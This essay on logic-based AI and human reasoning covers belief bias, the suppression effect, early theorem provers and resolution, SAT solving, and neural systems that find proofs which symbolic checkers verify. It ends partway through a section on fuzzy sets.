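A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people judge such arguments by their logic or by whether they already believe the conclusion. One pair of premises was:

No addictive things are inexpensive.
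Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the inexpensive ones can't be. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. But most people believe the second conclusion and disbelieve the first.

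In the first experiment, 24 students read four short passages, written like news articles, that mixed the premises with other sentences. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. In the second experiment, some students read only the premises, and in the third, students received stronger instructions to accept a conclusion only if it followed logically. The table gives the percentage of conclusions the students accepted.

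| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Belief had a large effect in all three experiments. In the first, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid. But logic had a large effect too. When the conclusion was unbelievable, students were at least four times as likely to accept it if the argument was valid, so they must have had some grasp of implication.

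In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other, so the students didn't divide into logical and illogical ones. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within the same person.

Students' explanations of their reasoning support the same conclusion. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers, some while working and some afterward. When the argument was valid but unbelievable, 25 of them mentioned both premises, and 24 of those accepted the conclusion. Of the other 23, only five accepted it. Some explanations may have been rationalizations, but *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* reports evidence that doesn't depend on them. The time people spent looking at the parts of a problem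 suggests that they notice conflicts between belief and logic and need extra time to resolve them.

Rejecting an unbelievable conclusion is often sensible outside the laboratory, as Harman argued. The students had to set this habit aside and judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and they did so part of the time.

### An extra premise

McCarthy's advice taker relied on modus ponens, which people accept almost without exception when they have no prior beliefs about the subject. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* (Cariani and Rips, 2015) cites a review in which 89 to 100 percent of people did so, depending on the study. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne found an easy way to stop people from making this inference. Her participants read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Nearly all concluded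 that she will study there.

Byrne then added the premise "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library." Only 38 percent now accepted the conclusion. In later experiments on this suppression effect, about half of the participants typically accepted arguments with such a premise. Standard logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, so by its rules everyone who accepted the short argument should have accepted the longer one.

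Not every added premise has this effect. People who hear that Alicia got wet if it was raining, and that it was raining, conclude that she got wet. They still do when they also hear that she got wet if she fell into the pond. The premises about the pond and the library have the same form, since each pairs a new "if" with the original result. Byrne took this to show that people's readiness to use modus ponens depends on content as well as form. Bonnefon and Hilton point out that the sentence about the library states a precondition for studying there rather than another reason to do so, although it has the grammar of an ordinary if-then statement.

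Stenning and van Lambalgen (2005), in *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic*, argued that people do reason logically here, but with a logic that lets new information remove a conclusion. In their model, a listener first works out what the speaker means and then draws conclusions from that interpretation. "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" becomes a rule with room for exceptions:

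essay, no obstacle → studies in the library

The listener also uses closed-world reasoning, which treats an obstacle as absent unless something in the conversation suggests one. With only the original premises, nothing suggests an obstacle, so the conclusion follows. The remark about the library staying open leads the listener to add another rule:

library not open → obstacle

The listener now needs to know that the library is open before concluding that she will study there. Nobody has said that it is, so the listener draws no conclusion. A premise about having an exam would have given a second reason for studying without introducing an obstacle, and the listener would still have drawn the original conclusion.

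On this view, the people who reject Byrne's longer argument have not made a mistake. In their book, Stenning and van Lambalgen describe interpretation as a set of fast, automatic processes that are still logical, and give a version that networks of neurons could carry out. Their logic is non-monotonic, the kind McCarthy was counting on in the 1980s for common-sense reasoning. If they are right, Byrne's results are evidence against standard logic as a description of how people reason, but support the direction logicists were already taking.

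Cariani and Rips explain the same results while keeping the standard notion of validity, under which modus ponens is valid. They propose that an if-then statement is true when its second part holds in every relevant situation in which its first part holds. When the library's hours are mentioned, situations in which it is closed become relevant. In those situations she may have an essay to write but not study there, so the listener no longer accepts the original if-then statement, which modus ponens needs as a premise.

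The suppression effect alone does not show which of these accounts is right, because each lets context change the meaning of the premises. This flexibility is also a weakness, since a theorist who chooses an interpretation after seeing people's answers can make almost any answer look logical. The accounts are more convincing when the interpretation has independent support or predicts the result of a new experiment.

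### Moore's blocks and Levesque's puzzle

In *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982), Robert C. Moore used a simple puzzle to argue why AI needed logic. Three blocks stand in a row. The first is green and the last is blue, but the color of the middle one is not given. Is a green block next to a block that is not green?

A green block is next to one that is not green. If the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one. If it is not green, it is next to the first block, which is green. One can be sure that such a pair exists without knowing which pair it is.

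Moore listed three abilities that the solution requires: seeing that something with a certain property exists without knowing which thing has it, recognizing that a statement or its negation must be true, and reasoning by cases. He knew of no AI system that had these abilities without being explicitly based on logic. As a practical example, he noted that a doctor who can't decide between two diagnoses may not need to if both call for the same treatment. As far as he knew, the medical expert systems of the time could handle this situation only if their designers had foreseen it.

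He added that nobody is an expert on rows of blocks, "yet anyone can see the answer." But he did not test this, and a later puzzle suggests that he was too optimistic. The AI researcher Hector Levesque devised the puzzle, which has the same logical form. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are yes, no and "cannot be determined".

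The answer is yes, which follows from the same two cases. More than 80 percent of people get it wrong, according to a University of Toronto Magazine article on the psychologist Keith Stanovich. The puzzle also ran in a newspaper column, reproduced in Lifewire's *The Logic Question Almost Everyone Gets Wrong*. Of more than 200,000 answers, about 28 percent were "yes", 5 percent were "no" and 68 percent were "cannot be determined". Those readers were not a random sample, and they could tell from the column's title that the question was hard.

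The puzzles are not a perfect match, since Moore's doesn't offer "cannot be determined" as an answer, and a row of blocks may be easier to picture than three people looking at each other. Still, most people evidently don't consider both cases on their own. University of Toronto Magazine reports that most can solve the puzzle if told to think logically or consider all the possibilities. Moore was therefore largely right that ordinary people can reason by cases, but wrong to assume that they will whenever a problem calls for it.

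The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models predicts this kind of failure. According to the theory, people imagine a situation, or model, in which the premises are true and draw a conclusion from it. A careful reasoner then looks for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false, and accepts the conclusion only if there is none. *An overview of the mental model theory* lists among the theory's predictions that reasoning from one model is easier than reasoning from several, and that people tend to focus on one possible model and neglect the rest. Levesque's puzzle needs two models, one with Anne married and one with her unmarried. Belief bias also fits the theory if people search less hard for a counterexample when they already like the conclusion.

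The main rival in psychology is the theory that people apply formal rules such as modus ponens to the logical form of sentences. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird object in *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them* (2009) that people first have to recover that form from everyday language, and that nobody has explained how they do it. The psychologist Lance Rips wrote a computer program for the formal-rule theory, but its users had to type in the logical forms themselves. McCarthy's advice taker also needed someone to turn the facts about the airport into formulas.

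Mental models are closer to logic than they may appear. Premises imply a conclusion exactly when no counterexample exists, so Johnson-Laird's careful reasoner, who looks for counterexamples, is testing for logical validity without using rules of inference. A SAT solver can test an argument in much the same way, by looking for truth values that make the premises true and the conclusion false. The theory also gives some psychological support to Vityaev and Mantsivoda's emphasis on imagination. But people who get Levesque's puzzle wrong may also be imagining a consistent situation, one that leaves Anne's marital status unspecified.

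### Hinton's crows

Hinton has argued against symbolic AI using evidence from animals. In a 2023 interview quoted in Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI*, he said, "Crows can solve puzzles, and they don't have language." He thinks crows do this by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, not by storing and manipulating strings of symbols, and he concludes that an artificial neural network must be able to learn complicated things in the same way.

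Belle, who works on logic and machine learning at the University of Edinburgh, replies that artificial networks are only loosely inspired by brains. Evolution may have given brains much of their structure before any learning begins, and nobody fully understands how a bird's neurons are wired or how the wiring produces its abilities. A crow's success therefore doesn't guarantee that an artificial network with a different design will succeed. This is a fair objection to the argument as Hinton stated it, but it matters less now that artificial networks have learned many complicated things, which is better evidence for his conclusion than the crow's success.

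Belle also writes that advocates of symbolic AI never explicitly claimed that the mind contains symbolic representations. McCarthy would have agreed, but Newell and Simon hypothesized that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system. If crows are generally intelligent and have no internal symbols, that hypothesis is false. But crows' lack of a spoken language doesn't prove that they have no internal symbols. Learning by changing connections between neurons doesn't prove it either, because a system can manipulate symbols at one level of description and do something else at a lower one, as a computer does when it runs a logic program by switching transistors. Stenning and van Lambalgen designed their model, which is both a logic and a possible neural process, with the same idea in mind.

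His other reply is that engineers don't need to copy nature. They built airplanes by understanding aerodynamics, without making feathers, and people invented arithmetic and calculators while knowing little about the brain. The experiments support this. A short logic program could solve Wason's card task and Levesque's puzzle without error, whereas most people fail at both. People are much better at recognizing faces and following conversations, tasks on which logic-based AI did badly. Reasoning differently from people evidently helps on some tasks, so that difference alone can't explain why logic-based AI fell behind on others.

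### The same errors in language models

Language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, have shown a similar dependence on familiar content. *Non-Zero Radius* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) summarizes earlier tests in which Google's PaLM 2 models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could do better than chance in familiar situations but made many errors in abstract reasoning, including syllogisms. The small version of PaLM 2 did better on syllogisms than the large one. Other models averaged 70 percent on a generalized form of modus ponens but only 23 percent on disjunctive syllogism, which infers "B" from "A or B" and "not A". Changes of wording also affected the results. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what neural networks can do now.

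People and language models could make similar errors for different reasons, so the errors don't show that they reason in the same way. A model learns from text that people wrote, so it may pick up their mistakes along with their knowledge. It may also do better with familiar content because similar sentences appeared more often in that text. Neither explanation requires the model to imagine situations or weigh the value of turning over a card, as people do according to the psychological theories. Those theories differ on the process, but in all of them content can affect the answers.

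Errors are more useful for ruling theories out. One theory of syllogisms held that people reason logically but misread the premises, for example by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are also A. Evans and colleagues used only premises that mean the same thing when reversed, such as "no A are B". This misreading could not then cause errors, but belief bias remained, so the theory could not explain the bias.

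Correct answers can come from different processes too. Dong and colleagues describe a neural network that represents each category as a sphere and judges syllogisms without any training data. One syllogism has the premises that some Greeks are rich and no philosophers are rich, and the conclusion that some Greeks are not philosophers. The network tests the conclusion by trying to put the whole sphere of Greeks inside the sphere of philosophers. This separates the Greeks from the rich, which contradicts the first premise, so the network finds no counterexample and accepts the argument. The argument has the same form as the valid one about cigarettes. A theorem prover would also accept it, but by applying rules to formulas, so the answer alone doesn't show which program produced it.

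## Finding answers and checking them

Vityaev and Mantsivoda claim that people don't reason by logical inference, and that inference only records and verifies results found by other means. If they are right, researchers who used logic to search for answers chose the wrong tool. The second claim is false in general, because logic programs have settled questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. But it describes much of recent AI mathematics fairly well, since a neural network often finds the proof and a symbolic program then checks it.

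The charge that researchers misunderstood human reasoning also suggests that a program would find answers better by working more like a person. Two early programs allow a comparison, because they worked on the same theorems and only one imitated people.

### The Logic Theorist and Wang's algorithm

Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine, better known as the Logic Theorist, relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but may fail. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) compares these heuristics to methods that researchers had observed in people solving problems. The program's theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its early chapters cover propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if".

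The Logic Theorist could work backward from the theorem it was trying to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would yield that theorem by modus ponens, then made the missing premise its next goal. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and most of its failures came when it ran out of time or memory. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original.

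The logician Hao Wang took a different approach in the summer of 1958, which he described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960). His first program used an algorithm that always gives the right answer in propositional logic, given enough time and memory. It writes assumptions to the left of an arrow and possible conclusions to the right. The line is correct if at least one statement on the right must be true whenever everything on the left is true. Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The program proves it in three steps:

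not (P or Q) → not P
→ not P, (P or Q)
P → (P or Q)
P → P, Q

The first step removes a "not" by moving "P or Q" to the other side of the arrow. The second does the same with P, and the third splits "P or Q" into its parts. The last line must be correct because P is on both sides. No step requires guessing, and each one removes a logical word, so the process always ends. If the program ends with a line that has no letter on both sides, it has found a case in which the original statement is false.

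| | Logic Theorist | Wang's first program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 |
| Proved, of the first 52 theorems | 38 | 52 |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | no proof after 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |

Wang's program needed less than five minutes to prove all 52 theorems. It proved more than 200 theorems in about 37 minutes, of which less than three were spent on the proofs and the rest on reading the input and printing. Wang's program and the Logic Theorist ran on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable. But even on a faster computer, the Logic Theorist would not have proved all 52 theorems. Its designers knew of one it could not prove and suspected there was another.

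Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued that heuristics were necessary because an automatic procedure that generates every possible proof in turn would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked an especially inefficient algorithm for the comparison. His own proved the theorem in less than a quarter of a second, not counting input and output.

Martin Davis, a logician who wrote one of the first theorem provers in 1954, thought the two sides disagreed largely because they had different goals. In *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (Davis, 2001), he pointed out that the designers of the Logic Theorist wanted to understand how people find proofs, whereas Wang wanted an efficient prover. Davis doubted that the program had contributed much to the theory of human thought, but he credited it with techniques that many later provers used, such as working backward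 from a goal and breaking it into smaller problems.

Wang's success also had limits. Each "if and only if" in a formula splits the proof in two, so a formula with 13 of them took about 16,000 lines. In about an hour, another of his programs proved about 85 percent of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters, which use "all" and "some". The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that a later run on another IBM computer, Stretch, proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours coding them. But Wang had found that all the theorems in those five chapters belonged to a simple class that an algorithm can always decide. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists for first-order logic as a whole.

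Wang also tried to make a machine choose theorems worth proving, which was much harder to mechanize than proving a given theorem. His program formed and tested about 14,000 formulas an hour and kept about 1,000 theorems, but so many were trivial that he did not try to analyze them. Harman later raised the same problem about belief, that there are endless true consequences not worth having.

Imitating people did help in another early program. Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Machine, which Davis also describes, used coordinates to simulate the careful diagram that a student would draw. If two angles looked equal in the diagram, the program might be able to prove them equal. This resembles the imagination that Vityaev and Mantsivoda want AI to model. The diagram was useful because measuring it takes little computation and rules out many false leads, and these advantages don't depend on students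 using diagrams too.

### How resolution works, and how its search grows

Resolution, the most influential method of the 1960s, did not try to imitate people. Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof simple enough for a person to grasp at once. J. A. Robinson saw no reason for a computer to keep to this limit. *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) introduced a single inference rule, which he called "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented".

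The resolution rule combines two statements when one contains the negation of a part of the other. From "A or B" and "not A or C", it derives "B or C". If the statements contain variables, the program first looks for a substitution that makes the two parts identical except for the negation.

To prove a conclusion, the program adds the conclusion's denial to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction. This works because premises imply a conclusion exactly when the premises and its denial cannot all be true (Brachman and Levesque 2005, *Resolution*). Robinson proved that his rule is complete, meaning that if these statements cannot all be true, some finite series of resolutions will derive a contradiction.

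Moore's puzzle about three blocks is a small example. The blocks are labeled A, B and C in order, and the first four lines below give the facts the proof needs. The fifth is the denial that a green block is next to a non-green one. It means that for any x and y, either x is not next to y, or x is not green, or y is green.

1. next(A, B)
2. next(B, C)
3. green(A)
4. not green(C)
5. not next(x, y), or not green(x), or green(y)
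6. not green(A), or green(B) (from 1 and 5)
7. green(B) (from 3 and 6)
8. not green(B), or green(C) (from 2 and 5)
9. not green(B) (from 4 and 8)
10. contradiction (from 7 and 9)

The proof takes five steps, but a program has to find them. Suppose it combines every pair of statements it has. The five starting statements make 15 pairs, counting each statement paired with a copy of itself, and these yield five new statements. The ten statements make 55 pairs, which yield 23 more. The program now has 33 statements and 561 pairs to try, one of which gives the contradiction.

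By then it has derived 28 statements, of which the proof uses four. One of the others is that if block A is next to itself, then block B is green, which follows from the premises but is useless. A program with hundreds of facts about the world would derive far more such statements, and each could combine with others to produce more, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. Davis writes that bare resolution could easily produce many thousands of statements without reaching a proof.

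Robinson knew that the simplest way to use his rule was inefficient, and he ended the paper with ways to reduce the search. His method was still a great improvement on earlier ones, which replaced the variables with particular terms before looking for a contradiction. With 100 names to choose from, a statement with three variables has a million special cases. Resolution makes only the substitutions that let two statements combine.

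In an earlier program, Robinson had relied on the mathematician at the computer to choose the useful terms. He imagined a "benevolent and omniscient demon" who would supply them instead. Davis notes that Robinson had already conjectured that finding these terms was the creative part of constructing a proof. This is close to Vityaev and Mantsivoda's view that people find a result by intuition and use logic for the rest, although Robinson hoped that resolution would largely replace the demon.

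### Moore on the failures of the 1960s

Resolution encouraged researchers to try theorem proving on problems outside mathematics. For example, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (Green, 1969) describes a question-answering system that uses first-order logic as its language and a resolution prover to deduce answers. Researchers doing such work aimed to describe any problem in logic, state its solution as a theorem, and have the prover find a proof.

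The search grew exponentially or worse with the number of formulas, and general rules for guiding it were too weak. Many AI researchers concluded that using logic for problem solving was hopelessly inefficient. Moore disagreed. He thought the programs had failed because they had little control over which inferences to make, and because their designers had written the axioms without considering how a program would use them.

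He illustrated the problem of control with the rule that a person is Jewish if their mother is. A program can use this rule backward or forward without changing its meaning. To find out whether Ruth is Jewish, a program working backward checks whether her mother is, then whether her maternal grandmother is, and so on without end. A program working forward uses the rule only when it has established that somebody is Jewish. From the fact that Ruth's maternal grandmother is Jewish, it derives that her mother is and then that Ruth is, and it stops.

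Some early provers used every rule in both directions, which repeated a lot of work. Others used every rule backward, since this at least kept the search relevant to the goal. But the better direction depends on the rule and on the other rules used with it, so no single policy for all rules could work well.

The wording of the axioms matters too. Moore gave three ways to define "above" in terms of "on", all equivalent for any finite number of objects. One is suited to listing everything above a given object, and another to listing everything below it. The third, which lets x be above y whenever x is above some z and z is above y, is hard to control for any purpose. Designers had usually preferred short, simple axioms. Moore compared this preference to ordinary programming, where the shortest program for computing a number can take exponentially more steps than a slightly longer one.

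Researchers had already found some remedies. The programming language PLANNER let them mark a rule for forward or backward use. Others, including Hayes and McDermott, had proposed or built systems that reasoned about which inferences to make. Robert Kowalski found ways to write axioms so that a standard deduction method would run them as an efficient program. This work led to logic programming and the language Prolog.

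Moore's examples are good evidence that careless control was enough to make the early provers fail, but they don't show that better control would have made everyday reasoning work. Each remedy needed a person to decide how the program should use its knowledge. McDermott, who had built such a system himself, later objected that this amounted to programming. Moore himself expected further research to uncover difficulties that nobody had yet diagnosed.

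### Results that symbolic search found first

If symbolic inference could only write down results that people already had, no logic program would ever have settled an open question. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave a famous counterexample in 1996. His program EQP solved a problem that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define it. Two say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is:

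not (not (x or y) or not (x or not y)) = x

It is easy to check that this equation holds in every Boolean algebra, but hard to show that any system obeying the three equations is a Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski had worked on the problem and passed it on to others, but none of them solved it. EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days, as McCune reported in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997).

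People had done part of the work. Steve Winker had already proved that deriving a simpler condition from the equations would be enough, and EQP derived that condition. McCune also chose settings that limited the search, such as a maximum length for equations. But nobody knew the proof beforehand, so EQP was not just writing down a proof that someone had found by intuition.

In 2016, a SAT solver answered another open question, which was whether one can color every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer.

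Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then yields two conditions:

red(3) or red(4) or red(5)
not red(3) or not red(4) or not red(5)

The solver found a coloring that works for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and it proved that no coloring works from 1 to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways to color 7,825 numbers, too many to try one at a time, so the solver divided the problem into about a million parts, using heuristics the researchers designed for the purpose, and ruled out huge groups of colorings at once. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

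These cases refute the claim that symbolic inference never finds anything new, but they may not be typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* describes provers as tools that researchers use to attack open questions in mathematics and logic, while Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* states that they never had widespread success in mathematics. The two assessments are compatible. The problems in both cases above can be stated exactly in a few lines and need very little background theory, so a program can search for an answer without first learning a field. Most mathematical research is harder to set up in this way.

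### Neural networks that find proofs for symbolic programs to check

If Vityaev and Mantsivoda are right, a system should do better when something like intuition looks for the proof and logic checks it. As evidence, they cite a hybrid system they call GeometryAI, probably Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, and say such systems outperform purely symbolic ones.

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the facts in a geometry problem. If it does not reach the required conclusion, a language model suggests adding a point to the diagram, and the engine tries again. For example, suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Adding the midpoint of the third side divides the triangle into two smaller ones whose sides match, and the result follows. The problem does not mention this point, and there is no limit to how many points one could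 add.

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of their system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high school competition.

| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Language model GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
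| Symbolic engine with AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

This fits both the prediction and Moore's diagnosis well. The engine could already check each deduction, and it improved when something guided its search. It solved four more problems with hand-written guidance than it did alone, and 11 more with guidance learned from examples. The points added to the proofs are also the kind of thing Robinson had wanted his demon to supply. According to Davis, a different Robinson, the logician Abraham Robinson, had remarked in 1957 that the extra points and lines in a geometry proof are among the terms a theorem prover has to find.

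Besides checking, the symbolic engine carried out all the deductions between one suggestion and the next. It also produced the training data, about 100 million theorems with proofs, by working out the consequences of random diagrams. The language model therefore acquired its "intuition" from the results of symbolic inference. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined the engine's techniques with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the same problems without a language model, so part of the gap between 14 and 25 had come from leaving out a good symbolic method.

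DeepMind's AlphaProof works in the proof checker Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. A neural network suggests the next step. Lean rejects the step if it is invalid, and otherwise reports what remains to be proved. Completed proofs become training examples for the network. Avigad notes that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the program took up to three days on some of them.

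Lean verifies the proofs, as Vityaev and Mantsivoda would expect, but this also helps the network find them. A network that trains on its own proofs needs a reliable way to reject bad ones, because it would otherwise learn to repeat their mistakes.

Avigad wrote in February 2025 that researchers disagreed about whether AI needs a proof checker like Lean to become good at mathematics. That July, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose without using a proof checker, and human graders marked them. Neural networks could evidently find difficult proofs without symbolic help, at least at that level.

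They can now do so in research. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies two other central conjectures in analysis, one of which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before. The proof came first and Lean then verified it, which is the order Vityaev and Mantsivoda describe.

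Software verification is changing in a similar way. Writing a formal proof that a program behaves correctly used to take so much expert labor that few projects attempted it. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs it had found in some of them. Users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof.

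Wang had expected something like this in 1960, though he did not expect the new proofs to come from a neural network. He suggested that using machines to formalize known proofs would be easier than using them to find new ones, and that it might lead to machines checking new mathematics, a process comparable to debugging a program.

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure the statement means what it should. They may also want to understand why the result is true. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls at least at a certain rate, and he hoped to prove a faster rate. When an OpenAI model did so, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a version in Lean, but that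 he would need time to digest it.

### How hard logical search is

The question of how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one applies to the Logic Theorist, resolution and SAT solvers. Computer scientists usually study it through satisfiability, the problem that SAT solvers address. A program can quickly check a proposed solution by putting its true-or-false values into the formula and computing whether the formula is true. Finding a solution by trying every possibility can take 2^n attempts for a formula with n variables, or about 10^30 attempts for 100 variables.

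NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Satisfiability belongs to NP, and Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that if it also belongs to P, then so does everything else in NP, including the problem of finding a formal proof of a given statement within a given length. If P equals NP, finding short proofs is not fundamentally harder than checking them. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, though most experts have long believed that it doesn't.

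The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim about 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition has at most three parts, like the conditions for Pythagorean triples. The claim is that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas. Researchers used this assumption to argue that many other problems are also hard.

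In October 2026, AI systems refuted it. The blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) covered OpenAI's proof under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is a harder problem. Both companies provided Lean versions. Anthropic's paper has a label saying that people understand "some parts" of it.

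This weakens an old argument against logic-based AI, which says that neither a mind nor a machine could rely on logical inference because it takes exponential time in the worst case. Nobody can now use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to support the claim about exponential time, and the many results that depended on the hypothesis have lost that support.

But the new algorithms have not made logical search fast. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks very slowly as n grows. Halving that fraction requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand variables to a trillion. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that even the better version of the algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.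 That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had proved in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

The refutation also leaves P versus NP open, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. Satisfiability could need more than polynomial time without needing exponential time. Other limits on logical search never depended on the hypothesis. No algorithm decides every case in first-order logic. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for some propositional formulas even the shortest resolution proof is exponentially long, so a program restricted to resolution cannot prove them quickly, however well it searches. The procedure that Davis programmed in 1954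 decides statements about adding whole numbers. He wrote that its great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its worst-case running time is known to grow faster than exponentially.

The argument from intractability was weak even while the hypothesis stood, because it was about the hardest cases. SAT solvers had been handling large industrial problems for decades, and they still work the same way. Any limit on solving satisfiability also applies to every method, so if no fast algorithm exists, a neural network that answers satisfiability questions quickly must sometimes be wrong. A logic program can be equally fast if its designers let it guess or give up, as the Logic Theorist did on 14 theorems. Worst-case hardness therefore cannot by itself explain why neural networks overtook logic-based AI.

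## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

The second common explanation for the decline of logic-based AI concerns what its formulas could express. Vityaev and Mantsivoda complain that true and false are too inflexible for everyday knowledge. That complaint could refer to any of four problems, and a doctor with a feverish patient might face them all:

- Ignorance: the doctor knows that the infection is bacterial or viral, but not which.
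- Uncertainty: the doctor thinks bacteria are the more likely cause.
- Vagueness: the patient's temperature is 38.4 °C, which may or may not count as a high fever.
- Contradiction: one laboratory finds bacteria in a sample and another finds none.

Two-valued logic handles ignorance well because, as Belle points out, its connectives and quantifiers already express it. "The infection is bacterial or viral" can be true when nobody knows which, and "some drug on this shelf will work" doesn't specify the drug. The solution to Moore's puzzle about the three blocks relies on this. A single probability can be less informative. A doctor who gives "bacterial" a probability of 0.5 may have no evidence at all, or may have seen a hundred similar patients, half of whom had bacterial infections.

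Contradictions are a problem for standard logic because they imply every statement. But the remedies that Harman and Hewitt proposed, such as isolating the contradiction or debating it, don't require truth values between true and false.

Uncertainty and vagueness are the best reasons for using numbers, but they require different kinds of numbers. Degrees of belief represent uncertainty by measuring how confident someone is that a statement is true, while degrees of truth represent vagueness by measuring how true the statement itself is. Someone who has just measured a man may be certain of his height and still think that "he is tall" is only partly true.

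### Fuzzy sets

In *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, developed a theory of vague categories. He noted that dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but that starfish and bacteria are ambiguous cases. An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't, while a fuzzy set gives each object a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He described such grades as precise but subjective.

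If the grades are degrees of truth, his definitions give a logic with these rules:

value of "not A" = 1 − value of A
value of "A and B" = the smaller of the two values
value of "A or B" = the larger of the two values

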